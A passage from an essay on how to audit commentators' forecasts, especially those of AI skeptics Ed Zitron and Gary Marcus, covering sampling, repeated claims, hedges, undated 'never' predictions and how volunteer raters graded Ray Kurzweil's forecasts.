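Garfinkel still thought the examples pointed to a bias toward dramatic, overconfident predictions. Some readers had suggested that anyone could compile a similar list about any public intellectual. He replied that very few people in their early twenties start an organization to prevent a catastrophe they expect within a decade. That answers the objection well for the nanotechnology example. Somebody could test the objection for the rest of the list by spending the same number of hours on the old writings of five comparable thinkers.

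The dispute also led to a complaint about double standards. Jotto999, who had already rejected Yudkowsky's forecasting record under a strict standard, retweeted Garfinkel's post. Rob Bensinger objected that if loosely worded successes don't belong in a track record, loosely worded failures don't either. Jotto999 replied that neither amounts to a real track record, but that when someone suggests he has been anticipating events well, it is fair to point out things he said that seem wrong.

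Jotto999 is right that a few bad misses can undermine a commentator's boast. But, as Bensinger argues, those misses should count toward a hit rate only if equally vague successes do too. If a critic counts Zitron's claim that Meta was "dying" as a miss, his fans can count his claim of a "bubble" as a hit as soon as share prices fall.

The comments on Jotto999's essay include a fairer assessment, by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, of a 2008 debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson about how suddenly AI would advance. Christiano looked for what each man had got right and wrong, though his judgments are still one reader's impressions. He thought Yudkowsky had been unusually good on whether progress would come from general methods, but that Yudkowsky's idea of a tiny group taking over the world looked even less likely than before. Hanson's very long timelines looked "particularly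 crazy" to him.

### What fact-checkers choose to check

Journalists also have to choose which of politicians' statements to check, and researchers have measured how much those choices differ. In *Checking how fact-checkers check*, Lim (2018) compared two American fact-checkers, PolitiFact and the Washington Post's Fact Checker. A *Matching claims appendix* by Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023) describes the design. Lim collected 1,178 PolitiFact articles and 325 from the Post about statements by the 2016 presidential candidates, covering September 2013 to November 2016. Two raters then decided which statements matched.

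In Lim's comparison of the Washington Post and PolitiFact, only 77 statements were checked by both, according to the Wikipedia article *Fact checking*. That is 24% of the Post's total but less than 7% of PolitiFact's. Lim also measured agreement between the verdicts on these statements using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The working paper's abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017), reports a kappa of 0.52 and describes this as much too low for social science.

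Lee and colleagues found far better agreement in their main study. Among 22,349 articles from PolitiFact and another fact-checker, Snopes, they matched 749 claims, and after some adjustments only one pair of verdicts conflicted. But the matched claims account for only about 7% of the articles, so the two organizations had mostly checked different things. Two fact-checkers could agree on every claim they both check and still report very different rates of falsehood for the same politician. Lee and colleagues also found that fact-checkers published more during major events such as the pandemic and the presidential election, so an archive of fact-checks over-represents whatever was in the news.

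The overlap can be much larger when two organizations follow one prominent speaker. *Cross-Checking Journalistic Fact-Checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) found that the Post had covered 77.4% of the false and misleading statements by Donald Trump that PolitiFact checked. The Post was trying to catalogue every false claim Trump made as president, which probably explains much of the difference. Two auditors of Zitron might get a similar overlap if one of them read everything he wrote.

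In *The Epistemology of Fact Checking* (2013), Uscinski and Butler criticized fact-checkers for how they selected statements, for treating a statement that contains several facts as one fact, and for rating predictions about events that had not happened yet. Michelle Amazeen replied in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking* (2015) that Uscinski and Butler had their own selection problem, because they had drawn examples from outlets that did not fact-check regularly or consistently.

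Amazeen also took agreement between fact-checkers as a sign of accuracy. Uscinski (2015), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naìve)*, replied that shared political bias could explain the agreement just as well. Similarly, Luu and the Reddit poster both found Zitron's predictions mostly wrong, but their agreement is weak evidence if both started from his best-known failures. Luu's decision to look beyond the Reddit list therefore matters more than their agreement.

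### Counting repeated claims

Even an auditor who reads everything must decide how to count repeated claims. The Argument found that Zitron had "called the top repeatedly", and it linked to six occasions when he said the bubble was about to burst. An auditor could count these as one failed prediction or six.

Suppose a commentator, Carol, makes ten distinct claims, and six of them come true. She makes one of the false claims 41 times and each of the other nine once, for 50 statements in all.

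| How the auditor counts | True | Total | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each statement | 6 | 50 | 12% |
| Each distinct claim | 6 | 10 | 60% |
| Each statement, if Carol had repeated a true claim instead | 46 | 50 | 92% |

Carol predicts equally well in every row, but her per-statement figure ranges from 12% to 92% depending only on which claim she repeats most.

Counting each statement separately also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. A hit rate of 12% from 50 independent results would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points either way. But Carol's 41 repeats all share one outcome, so she has only ten results, and the margin on her 60% hit rate is about 30 points.

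Distinct claims are therefore the right unit for measuring accuracy, but repetition matters for judging Carol's influence. If each statement appears in its own newsletter, a reader who opens one at random has a 44 in 50 chance of finding a false prediction. Repetition is also a sign of emphasis. If she spends most of her career predicting a crash, a correct guess about a product launch doesn't make up for being wrong about the crash.

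Repeating a failed claim is also evidence about a commentator's track record. Luu's example is the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who predicted imminent mass starvation in his 1968 book *The Population Bomb*. Food production rose instead, but in 2015 Ehrlich said that his language "would be even more apocalyptic today". An auditor who merges fifty years of such warnings into one miss should still note that Ehrlich never changed his mind.

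It can be hard to tell whether a repeated prediction counts as a new one. A repeat with a new deadline is a new claim, but "about to burst" has no exact deadline. An auditor could decide in advance that the phrase means within twelve months, and count any repeats within that period as the same claim. Under this rule, Zitron could have made at most three separate claims between March 2024 and April 2026, and two of them would already have failed.

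The Argument also points out that Zitron's reasons changed while his conclusion stayed the same. In 2024 and 2025 he mostly argued that companies weren't really using AI, and in 2026 he mostly alleged fraud. An auditor can merge these arguments into one prediction about the bubble but should record the reasons separately, because the claim about usage can be wrong even if the bubble bursts.

An auditor can report both figures in a few words. For Carol, the auditor could write: "Six of ten distinct claims came true (60%). Counting every appearance, 6 of 50 did (12%), because one false claim appeared 41 times." Readers can then use whichever figure fits their question. If the auditor gives only one, Carol's critics or fans will suspect that the auditor chose it to suit the other side.

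### Ways to draw the sample

The most thorough method is to use every post. davegoldblatt, for example, used Marcus's Substack posts from 2022 to 2026. An auditor who uses every post can't choose claims that favour one result, but the archive itself may be unrepresentative. It leaves out interviews and social media, where people often speak more bluntly, and anything the author has deleted. The years in which the author wrote most will also count most in the score.

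Reading a random sample of posts takes much less work than reading them all, and drawing the same number from each year stops one busy year from dominating. The main weakness is that a sample can miss rare predictions. If only 2% of posts mention a claim, a sample of 40 posts has about a 45% chance of missing it, and that claim could be the one that made the commentator famous.

A random sample of posts is also more likely to include claims that are often repeated, even if the auditor merges the repeats afterwards. Suppose Carol's 50 statements are in 50 separate newsletters, all from one year, and an auditor draws ten at random. Only nine newsletters lack her favourite false claim, so the auditor is certain to find it. Each of her other claims has a one in five chance of turning up. On average, the auditor will find 1.2 distinct true claims and 1.6 distinct false ones. Over many such samples,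 only 43% of the claims found will be true, compared with 60% of all her distinct claims.

The auditor can fix this by searching the archive to count how often each claim appears, then dividing the weight of each appearance by that count. The favourite claim turns up 8.2 times in an average sample, and each appearance now counts as 1/41 of a claim, so together they count as 0.2. The other false claims add 0.6, which brings the false total to 0.8. The true claims total 1.2, so the share of true claims is 60% again.

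The auditor can also use a list that somebody else made. This stops the auditor from picking convenient claims, but it leaves the choice to whoever compiled the list. If that person was simianwords, the result is settled before the scoring starts. A list is much safer if its compiler made it for another purpose, before anyone knew the outcomes.

An auditor who cares about influence might choose the most-read pieces, which are likely to contain unusually bold predictions. Luu quotes the security researcher Michał Zalewski, who says the surest way to become popular is to take strong positions that "leave no room for doubt". Popularity can also depend on the outcome, because many people will look up an article that predicted a crash after a crash happens. The auditor should therefore use readership figures from the first month, if they are available.

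Asking a chatbot for a list, as Luu did, is the quickest method, but nobody knows how likely the chatbot was to include any given prediction, so the kind of correction that worked for Carol isn't possible. The auditor can at least ask several models, word the request in different ways, and see how much the lists differ. Who asks also matters. In Daniel Miessler's *Everything Daniel Has Said About AI Since 2016, Graded by His AI*, his own AI finds 44 predictions and marks only four as wrong. That count may well be correct, but a skeptical reader would want to search the archive for other wrong predictions.

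For most audits, I would use a random sample by year, with the correction for repeats, and score the famous predictions separately. The sample gives an estimate of how often the commentator is right, and the separate scores are for readers who only want to know about the famous predictions.

### Which skeptic to audit

An auditor first has to choose whose claims to sample. Luu picked Zitron because he was the most widely cited AI skeptic Luu had seen. Zitron's prominence is a good reason to check his reliability, but it makes him a poor stand-in for skeptics in general.

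Heer complains that the media keep presenting Zitron as the AI skeptic when there are more qualified, sober and accurate critics. Luu recommends a writer called whitequark, whose reasoning he disagrees with but considers sound. Whitequark has a much smaller audience than Zitron. Zalewski thinks provocative opinions get more attention, which leads the people who voice them to gradually radicalize themselves. If he is right, the most quoted skeptic will usually be more extreme than the typical one, and an audit of that person will probably make skeptics as a group look more reckless than they are.

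Choosing someone who is famous for a success has the opposite effect. A reader commented on Astral Codex Ten that so many people make predictions that somebody has probably predicted any given event, and we generally hear only about the successes. If 1,000 commentators each predicted five yes-or-no events by tossing a coin for each one, about 31 of them would get all five right by chance.

For his earlier review of futurists, Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and looked at those whose predictions were old enough to check. The list favours famous people, but using it kept him from choosing anyone for having failed. Someone could do the same for AI skeptics by listing everyone whom a few major newspapers quoted as doubting AI in 2023, then drawing ten names at random, which might leave out Zitron and Marcus.

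## Which statements can be scored

An auditor can check whether a statement can be scored by trying to complete the sentence "This was false if ___ by ___" with something observable in the first blank and a date in the second. Both should come from the commentator's own words, and the auditor should fill them in before looking up what happened.

Zitron's attack on Google's forecast for Gemini is easy to score, because it was false if Gemini had 500 million users by the end of the year. The warning in his more recent essay, *The Rot-Bomb Bubble* (Zitron, 2026), can't be scored. He wrote on 1 December that nine companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, were carrying $4 trillion worth of "time-bombs", meaning commitments such as leases that have not started yet and contracts that a company must pay for whether or not it uses what it ordered. Anyone can check those amounts, but they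 describe the present. Zitron didn't predict a specific outcome or a date, and he added that nobody knows how large each explosion will be, whether it will hurt anyone besides the company concerned, or when it will come.

Zitron reports in the essay that Google had $213.4 billion of commitments due within twelve months. He could have used this figure to make a prediction that anyone could score a year later, for example, that Google would cancel or renegotiate a tenth of that sum before it came due.

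A statement can't be scored if it lacks a date or a measurable term, or if it is hedged in a way that fits either outcome. Some statements that can be scored were so likely to come true that we learn nothing from scoring them.

### Missing dates and missing measures

Marcus (2026), in *Two ways it might all fall apart*, wrote that he still expected "the whole thing to collapse, sooner or later", maybe suddenly and maybe as "a slow fizzle". He gave no date and little way to measure a collapse, so a crash next week or a gentle decline in the 2040s would fit the prediction.

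An undated prediction can still be a good one. In his review of futurists, Luu found the timing of predictions by Bill Gates and other early Microsoft leaders too vague to score, yet he credited them with "uncanny accuracy" about which technologies would matter. An auditor can therefore leave a prediction out of the score without judging the person who made it, and can still describe the prediction in words.

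When a prediction has no stated measure, admirers can match it to almost anything that happens later. The designer Buckminster Fuller once said the world would have a realistic accounting system for wealth, which he thought was really about energy. Fans now credit him with predicting Bitcoin because mining it uses energy. Luu went back to the interview and found that Bitcoin doesn't come close to what Fuller described.

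An auditor may sometimes supply a detail that the commentator left out. If Zitron defines a term in one essay and uses it in another, the auditor can fairly apply the same definition, provided he wrote it before the outcome. A fixed convention, such as reading "about to burst" as "within twelve months", is also fair if the auditor applies it to every commentator. But picking the date after seeing what happened is unfair, because the prediction is then the auditor's rather than the commentator's.

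### When has a bubble burst?

Both men's best-known financial prediction is that the AI bubble will burst, which is harder to score than it sounds. *Is the AI industry in a bubble*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines a bubble as a period when prices greatly exceed the value that long-term fundamentals justify. Since nobody can observe that value directly, the post uses financial measures, including investment in building data centres, to judge whether a bubble has popped.

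The choice of measure made a big difference in November 2026. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *'Doesn't answer the big questions'*, reported that the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, was worth roughly $70 trillion at its record on 6 October. By 20 November it had lost about $8 trillion, or more than 11%, as investors worried about whether AI spending would pay off and about Nvidia, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned. Nvidia reinstated him on 23 November, 11 days after he left, and the index regained about $3 trillion in a day.

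If an auditor had defined a burst as a 10% fall in the index from its peak, the bubble would have burst by 20 November, though on the 23rd the index was only about 7% below its peak. Under a 20% rule, it would not have burst. Neither rule is obviously right, and a rule based only on AI companies' shares might be better than both. The auditor has to choose a rule before looking at the prices, and say whether the fall has to last.

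The two skeptics disagreed about those weeks too. On 5 November, Marcus (2026) wrote that the bubble "may finally have popped". On 20 November, when the index had its lowest close of the slide so far, Zitron wrote that the bubble "is yet to burst", though he thought it was well on the way.

That sentence shows that his older prediction, that the bubble would pop no later than the second quarter of 2026, was a miss. He did not define "pop", but by his own account the bubble still hadn't burst nearly five months after the deadline. If the slide in November turns out to have been the start of a collapse, an auditor could call the prediction a near miss. In the exchange that Tsai reproduces, the question began "If you had to guess", so his answer shouldn't be scored as though he had claimed 99% certainty.

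Zitron also defined what he means by a burst in *AI Bubble 2027*, from around August 2025. He described a series of events in which big technology companies pull away from AI, investment dries up, and AI companies die because they can't raise money, go public or find buyers. He listed things he believed would have to happen, and was firmest that either OpenAI or Anthropic "has to die". The table compares some of his expectations with the situation in late November and early December 2026. CoreWeave builds and rents out AI data centres.

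| What Zitron expected | What he left open | Where it stood |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's growth slows | By how much, and when | Quarterly revenue passed $100 billion for the first time |
| OpenAI or Anthropic collapses | When | Neither had collapsed |
| Going public is "nigh-on impossible" for both | How close to impossible | Anthropic had gone public |
| A big technology company stops its AI spending spree and says so | When | Zitron wrote that the big companies were still spending hundreds of billions |
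| CoreWeave dies | When | Still in business, though its shares had more than halved in the six months to late October |

The bubble had not burst by these terms, regardless of what the stock market did in November. But most of the rows can't count as misses, because Zitron gave no deadline and could still be right about all of them.

The exception is Anthropic's stock market listing. "Nigh-on" doesn't entirely rule out a listing, but if an auditor reads it as a 5% chance, the listing adds 0.90 to the sum of squared gaps, close to the maximum of 1 for a single prediction. Zitron had also said that a successful listing would expose the companies' "rotten economics". That claim can't be scored until the phrase is defined in measurable terms, because one investor may see rotten economics where another sees early growth.

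In the same essay, Zitron cited a venture capitalist's estimate that the industry would run out of money in six quarters if investors kept spending at the current pace. From this he worked out that things would have "truly collapsed" around February 2027, though he also wrote that he was not going to give a strict timeline. An auditor could reasonably list this as an open prediction, conditional on investors keeping up that pace, and check it in March 2027.

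Marcus gives an auditor less to score. In August 2025 he told Fortune (2025) "We are off the cliff", comparing the industry to the cartoon coyote who hangs in the air before he falls. He did not say when the fall would come, so the market's climb to its October record over the following year does not prove him wrong. The day after his post about the bubble popping, he published five predictions about what would happen next, and an auditor should apply the test to each one separately.

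### Hedges

It was reasonable for Marcus to write that the bubble "may finally have popped" when nobody knew whether it had. His readers will remember that he called it if the market crashes, but a recovery wouldn't prove him wrong, because he only said "may". He hedged more strongly in *Is this the moment when the Generative AI bubble finally deflates?*, where he answered his own question with "Hard to say, but definitely not out of the question".

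Luu excluded statements that something "may" happen from his review of futurists because he thought nothing could show them to be false. One reader was annoyed that Luu had criticized the futurists for being too certain but refused to grade them whenever they expressed uncertainty. On reflection, the reader decided that the criticism and the refusal were mostly unrelated, and that a "may" is worse for building a track record than a confident claim or a probability.

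An auditor who marks a "may" prediction correct when the event happens must also decide how to score it when the event doesn't happen. Marking it wrong would treat "may" as "will", and leaving it out would give every hedger a perfect record. A commentator could then write that OpenAI, Anthropic and every other AI company may go bankrupt, and collect a hit each time one failed.

Scoring only unhedged statements can make people seem more overconfident than they are. Suppose a commentator makes 100 statements about the future, hedges 80 of them, and gets most of the other 20 wrong. An auditor who scores only those 20 will make the commentator look reckless, even though most of their statements were cautious. An audit that accuses someone of overconfidence should therefore also report the share of statements they hedged.

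The auditor can also use hedged statements by grouping all the dated ones that say "may" and counting how often the event happened. If it happened 60% of the time, readers learn how to interpret that commentator's "may" in future. If it happened 5% of the time, they learn that the word mostly added drama. This figure should stay separate from the hit rate, because a statement that something may happen isn't wrong just because it didn't happen.

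The better solution is for commentators to state their own confidence levels, as Luu does so that he can check later how well calibrated he was. Marcus could have written in November that he was 70% sure the S&P 500 would be at least 20% below its October peak on 1 July 2027. That would have taken one more sentence, and he would still have admitted that he might be wrong.

### Collapse or raise money

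Zitron predicted that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money. The Reddit poster counted this as a miss, as if Zitron had predicted only a collapse. OpenAI raised the money, so the prediction as written came true.

Luu still left out the prediction that OpenAI would collapse or raise money. He reasoned that a company normally covers its costs, and if it can't, it tries to raise money. If that fails, it shuts down or somebody buys it. The prediction therefore said little more than that OpenAI would not cover its costs, and OpenAI's own projections already showed costs exceeding revenue. Luu thinks anyone could reasonably have made the prediction with at least 99.9% confidence.

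The prediction passes the test at the start of this section, because it would be false if OpenAI neither collapsed nor raised much money in the period Zitron had in mind. But hardly anyone expected that outcome, so someone who believed OpenAI would thrive and someone who believed it would fail would both have agreed with him.

Zitron seems to have meant something bolder, that raising money would only delay the collapse. Luu disagrees but doesn't count it as a miss, because OpenAI could still collapse. An auditor could therefore record the same passage as a miss, a hit or an open prediction, or leave it out, depending on how carefully they read it and which rule they apply next.

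There is a decent case for counting Zitron's prediction that OpenAI would need "a lot more money" as a hit. Luu's audit finds him wrong about almost everything, so leaving out a success would make it look biased, however good the reason. The prediction may also look safer now than it did then, because outcomes tend to seem inevitable once they have happened. If Zitron meant a sum that no start-up had ever raised, he predicted something remarkable, and OpenAI could have proved him wrong by cutting costs and getting by on less. Whether the prediction was nearly a tautology depends on how much money he meant.

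The reason to leave it out is mostly arithmetic, as it was with Alice's 97 safe predictions. A true prediction made with 99.9% confidence adds 0.000001 to the sum of squared gaps, while a false one made with 99% confidence adds 0.98. The table shows how the score changes when a commentator who has made ten bold predictions at 99%, all wrong, adds some safe ones at 99.9%.

| Predictions | Sum of squared gaps | Brier score | Hit rate |
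|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bold failures | 9.80 | 0.98 | 0% |
| 10 bold failures and 1 safe success | 9.80 | 0.89 | 9% |
| 10 bold failures and 990 safe successes | 9.80 | 0.01 | 99% |

The sum barely changes, which is what Luu means when he writes that such predictions contribute essentially nothing unless they are wrong. But each safe success lowers the average. The commentator in the bottom row therefore looks excellent despite being wrong every time the answer was in doubt.

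On balance Luu was right to keep the prediction out of the main score, because readers who look up Zitron's record want to know whether OpenAI is doomed, not whether it will need more money. He also explained the decision, so readers could disagree with it. He could have answered the charge of partiality more fully by also giving the score with the prediction included. His list is short enough that one extra hit would change the percentage by a few points, but the score would still be low.

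An auditor can identify near-tautologies without relying on the outcome by asking whether any informed person at the time believed the opposite. In a review of futurists, Luu gives the economist Bryan Caplan 100% accuracy and attributes this mostly to very conservative predictions and to taking the other side of other people's bad bets. If somebody was willing to bet against a prediction, it wasn't a tautology, however safe it sounds. Zitron's prediction about Gemini's 500 million users also passes this test, since Google disagreed with him. It is much harder to find anyone who thought OpenAI would soon cover its own costs, so predicting that it wouldn't is closer to a tautology.

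An auditor can't use a commentator's tone to decide which predictions to score. Zitron sounded certain that Google would miss its target, and discarding every prediction made with certainty would remove his worst failures. The rule also has to apply to optimists, so someone who predicts in December 2026 that next year's models will beat this year's on at least one benchmark should get no credit.

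### "Never" and "one day"

Some predictions can resolve in only one direction. If a skeptic says that AI will never write a good novel, one good novel would prove the skeptic wrong, but no number of bad ones could prove the skeptic right, because a good one could still come later. For the same reason, an optimist who says that AI will one day write a good novel can be proved right but never wrong.

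Auditors usually score only the predictions that have resolved, which can distort hit rates when predictions have no deadline. Suppose two commentators, Dave and Erin, consider the same 20 tasks. Dave says AI will never do any of them, and Erin says it will one day do them all. Ten years later, AI can do five. Only the predictions about those five tasks have resolved, so Dave's hit rate is 0% and Erin's is 100%.

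If AI had managed only one of the 20 tasks, or 19, Dave would still get 0% and Erin 100%. The scores are the same whether Dave was nearly right or very wrong, so readers can't use them to judge either person.

Scoring everything as of today doesn't work either, because it would give Dave 15 out of 20 and Erin 5 out of 20, even though Erin never said that AI would do these things within ten years. A fair scorer keeps undated claims of both kinds out of the hit rate and reports them separately, along with the time that has passed: "Of 20 things Dave said AI would never do, it did five within ten years." The time matters because a "never" that fails within 18 months suggests much worse judgment than one that lasts 30 years.

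Luu's audit has this tilt. He left out Zitron's claim that progress towards AGI would never happen, partly because nobody could ever reliably mark it as true. Yet he scored the claim that hallucinations would never become rarer, since it had already failed. Each decision makes sense by itself, but together they mean that a "never" claim from Zitron can only be scored as a miss. The prediction about going public has the same problem. Anthropic's listing refuted it, but if Anthropic had stayed private, the prediction could not yet have been scored as correct.

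The failed predictions are still wrong, but a hit rate calculated this way will understate how often Zitron is right about what AI can't do. How much it understates this depends on how many of his other "never" predictions have yet to be disproved.

When the subject is money, scoring only resolved claims favors the skeptics instead. Skeptics say that a crash will come one day, as Marcus did with "sooner or later", while optimists say that it will never come. An undated warning about the bubble can therefore become a hit but never a miss. If an auditor treats the calls of the top that The Argument collected from Zitron as undated, a crash in 2030 would turn them into hits. There is no reason to expect this bias to cancel the opposite one when an auditor mixes claims about money with claims about abilities.

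### Publishing the discards

An auditor who excludes statements should publish them, with the reason for excluding each one and the verdict it would have received on a generous reading. The entries for five of the examples above would look like this.

| Statement | Reason for leaving it out | Verdict on a generous reading |
|---|---|---|
| Zitron: OpenAI will collapse or raise a lot more money | Almost certain | True |
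| Zitron: progress towards AGI will never happen | Vague, and can only be proved false | Open |
| Zitron: a certain company will have to add subscriptions | No date | Arguably false |
| Marcus: the whole thing will collapse "sooner or later" | No date | Open |
| Marcus: the bubble "may finally have popped" | Hedge | Open |

The last column lets a reader check whether the filter changed the result. Suppose an auditor collects 100 statements about past events, discards 60 and finds that 10 of the remaining 40 came true, for a hit rate of 25%. If 15 of the discarded 60 also came true on a generous reading, the filter didn't change the hit rate, because 15 in 60 is also 25%. If 45 of them came true, the overall hit rate would be 55%, and the reader would want to examine those 45. They might all be near-tautologies, or the auditor might have been finding excuses to discard correct predictions.

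A report should give the share of predictions discarded next to the hit rate, because a commentator who got 25% of 40 scorable predictions right and had 60 others discarded has a different record from one with the same hit rate and only two discarded. A yearly breakdown would also help test Luu's suspicion that Zitron moved from dated predictions to open-ended ones after repeatedly being wrong. If the share without a date rose from, say, 30% in 2024 to 80% in 2026, that would support Luu, though Zitron might simply have learned that crashes are hard to time. If the share stayed flat, Luu's impression probably came from which posts ChatGPT happened to show him.

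## Judging outcomes with several raters

Once an auditor has a list of scorable predictions, someone has to decide which of them came true. This can be difficult. Graders have given Ray Kurzweil's predictions scores ranging from 3% to 94%. Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist who expects almost every kind of technology to improve at an accelerating rate, is far from an AI skeptic, but he is a useful example because so many people have graded his predictions.

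The most famous score of Ray Kurzweil's predictions is the one he gave himself. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010), he counted 115 of his 147 predictions about 2009 as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct", meaning off by a year or two. Together these make up the 86% that he told Fortune (2017) were correct. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* describes an earlier attempt in which he gave himself 102 out of 108, or 94%.

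Luu checked a Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's predictions that one of Kurzweil's business partners had cited in support of the 86% figure. Of the 59 predictions he could rate, 4 had come true (7%). Including three more that someone might argue came true raises the count to 7 out of 62 (11%). But more than half of the list is about 2019, while the 86% covers only predictions for 2009. Luu showed that the list doesn't support the claim, but he didn't regrade Kurzweil's 147 predictions.

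### Stuart Armstrong's volunteers

Stuart Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, came much closer to doing that. He split Kurzweil's predictions for 2009, from the 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, into 172 statements and asked volunteers to rate each one as true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false or false.

Armstrong recruited volunteers on Reddit and on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI. Eighteen people signed up and nine submitted ratings. According to a companion post to *Assessing Kurzweil*, each worked through the statements in a different random order. One rated all 172 statements and another rated only 10. The nine volunteers gave 531 ratings in total, or about three per statement. Of these ratings, 42% were true or weakly true, and 46% were false or weakly false.

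A second group of volunteers, on a website called Youtopia, rated all but one of the same statements and was much harsher. They judged 30% true or weakly true and 57% false or weakly false. Armstrong let them choose which statements to rate, but that can't explain the lower score because they rated nearly all of them. He also left out an instruction to judge each statement separately. Without it, a rater might mark a true statement down because the ones around it were wrong.

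In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019. Thirty-four people gave a total of 3,078 ratings, with 24 people rating every statement. About 24% of the ratings were true or weakly true, and roughly half were flatly false.

| Who graded | Predictions | What counted as true | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, first attempt | 108 | Correct or essentially correct | 94% |
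| Kurzweil, 2010 | 147 about 2009 | Correct or essentially correct | 86% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 about 2009 | True or weakly true | 42% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 171 about 2009 | True or weakly true | 30% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 105 about 2019 | True or weakly true | 24% |
| Luu, looser count | 62, various dates | True as written, plus borderline cases | 11% |
| Luu | 59, various dates | True as written | 7% |

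Kurzweil's 86% and the volunteers' 42% and 30% are all scores for the same book's predictions for 2009. Deadlines explain little of the gap, because Kurzweil allowed himself an extra year or two and Armstrong told his raters to accept anything that had come true by 2011. Dividing the text into predictions differently explains some of it, but if Armstrong's list had been Kurzweil's 147 predictions plus 25 misses, the score would still have been 74%. Most of the gap probably comes from how people interpreted the predictions and what they believed about the technology of 2009.

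A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* suggested several reasons why the raters' verdicts might differ from Kurzweil's own. The raters might not have known about the latest gadgets, or Kurzweil might have overestimated how widespread those gadgets were. When he wrote that people do something, he could have meant most people or only some. The commenter proposed showing the raters Kurzweil's arguments to see how many would change their verdicts, which would help separate ignorance from disagreement. Someone could also show raters Zitron's or Marcus's defence of a disputed prediction.

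Some of Kurzweil's readings of his own predictions are hard to defend, though. When Fortune asked him for a prediction that had failed, he named self-driving cars by 2009, but said this was "not completely wrong" because a few experimental ones existed. If a few experimental models are enough, hardly any forecast about technology can fail.

### Combining the votes

When several people rate the same prediction, the auditor has to combine their votes into one verdict. Luu mainly criticizes how the 2019 study did this. He was responding to Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, which used Armstrong's totals to place Kurzweil's record between "mediocre" and "fine".

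Of all 3,078 votes, 12% were "true", but that isn't the share of predictions that came true, because some raters skipped questions and predictions with more votes count for more in the total. Luu therefore averaged the votes on each prediction separately, with 1 for true and 5 for false. The best prediction scored 1.3, the next two 1.4 and 1.45, and the fourth 1.6. When the averages are rounded to the nearest whole number, only 3 of the 105 predictions, about 3%, come out as true.

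He is right that 12% of votes is not 12% of predictions, but skipped questions explain little of the difference. The raters cast 86% of the possible votes. Only four of them skipped predictions instead of working down the list in order, and Armstrong found that removing those four changed nothing to two significant figures. The two percentages would differ even if nobody had skipped anything. Suppose eight people rate ten predictions, and on each prediction one person votes true and seven vote false. Then 12.5% of the votes are "true", but every prediction averages 4.5, so none is rated true overall.

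Averaging pulls scores toward the middle. If three quarters of the raters call a prediction true and the rest call it false, the average is 2, or "weakly true". With averaging, only 32 of the 105 predictions (30%) come out as flatly false, although Karnofsky gives the pooled share of "false" as 52%. Averaging also treats "cannot decide" as halfway between true and false, when the rater may not have known.

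Luu accepts that someone could argue for the median or the most common verdict instead. For a hit rate, the simplest choice is probably a majority vote on each prediction, with a separate count of predictions without a majority. Readers can understand "most raters thought 15 of the 105 came true" (an invented figure) without knowing how anyone numbered the scale.

For 2009, with about three ratings per statement, no method of combining them can do much. One careless volunteer could change the verdict.

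### Strict and lenient readings

A rater can grade a prediction strictly, requiring every part to be right, or leniently, requiring only the main idea to be right. Here are three predictions graded both ways.

| Prediction | What happened | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks and genetic algorithms will be in wide use by 2019 | Neural networks were, genetic algorithms were not | False | Mostly true |
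| Most teaching will take place remotely by 2019 | It did for a while in 2020 | False | Near miss |
| There will be a recession in 2008, for a stated reason | There was a recession, but for another reason | False | True |

The first is a compound claim. Luu marked it wrong because Kurzweil joined its parts with "and". A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* thought it deserved credit despite the mistake about genetic algorithms (programs that improve solutions by imitating evolution), because people in 1999 would have dismissed the part about neural networks. Both readings are sensible. Luu's is better for judging whether you can rely on Kurzweil's statements as he writes them, and the commenter's for judging whether he noticed something others had missed.

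An auditor can avoid the choice by splitting the claim in two, but that can distort the score as well. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong listed these as separate statements, and one of his raters marked the first false and the second true. Kurzweil therefore got one out of two from that rater, even though intelligent roads hardly existed, because he had added that most local roads would not change. Splitting can also hurt the forecaster. If someone predicts an attack on a certain date and the number of deaths, both statements fail when there is no attack.

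To avoid this, the auditor can give each sentence one point, divided among its parts. Kurzweil would still get half a point for the roads, so the auditor should also report how many sentences were entirely correct.

Wrong dates are easier to judge, because the forecaster chose the date. In *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, Armstrong's rule was that a prediction of a major pandemic in 2018 should count as false or weakly false, but a prediction of one "around 2018" should count as true or weakly true. The second prediction is allowed more error because it claimed less precision.

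Armstrong also told raters to ignore the effects of COVID-19, which had just sent millions of students home. One commenter on his instructions remarked that Kurzweil's predictions about remote learning suffered from naming 2019 instead of 2020. Another replied that they wouldn't have succeeded anyway, since Kurzweil had expected remote learning to be normal and in 2020 it was an emergency measure. The second commenter was right, because the events of 2020 didn't show whether Kurzweil's idea of education was correct.

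It is less clear how to score a prediction that gets the outcome right but the cause wrong. Econlib's *Unconditional prediction is overrated* notes that a number of people predicted the 2008 recession, but the author can't recall anyone who blamed tight money, which the author thinks caused it. The author has more respect for someone who said that the outcome was uncertain and would depend on monetary policy. This is a reasonable view about whom to listen to, but it would be very hard to use as a scoring rule. Everyone agrees that there was a recession in 2008, but economists still argue about why, and an auditor who grades causes strictly has to settle that argument first.

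Luu scored the futurists' predictions by outcome, giving credit even when one came true in a different way than they had described. He says a stricter reading would have lowered their scores.

The choice between strict and lenient grading can affect a score more than the choice of grader. Luu gave Steve Yegge's predictions 4.5 out of 9 when grading them strictly, as written, and between 7 and 8 when giving credit for the right direction.

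### Arb Research and the near misses

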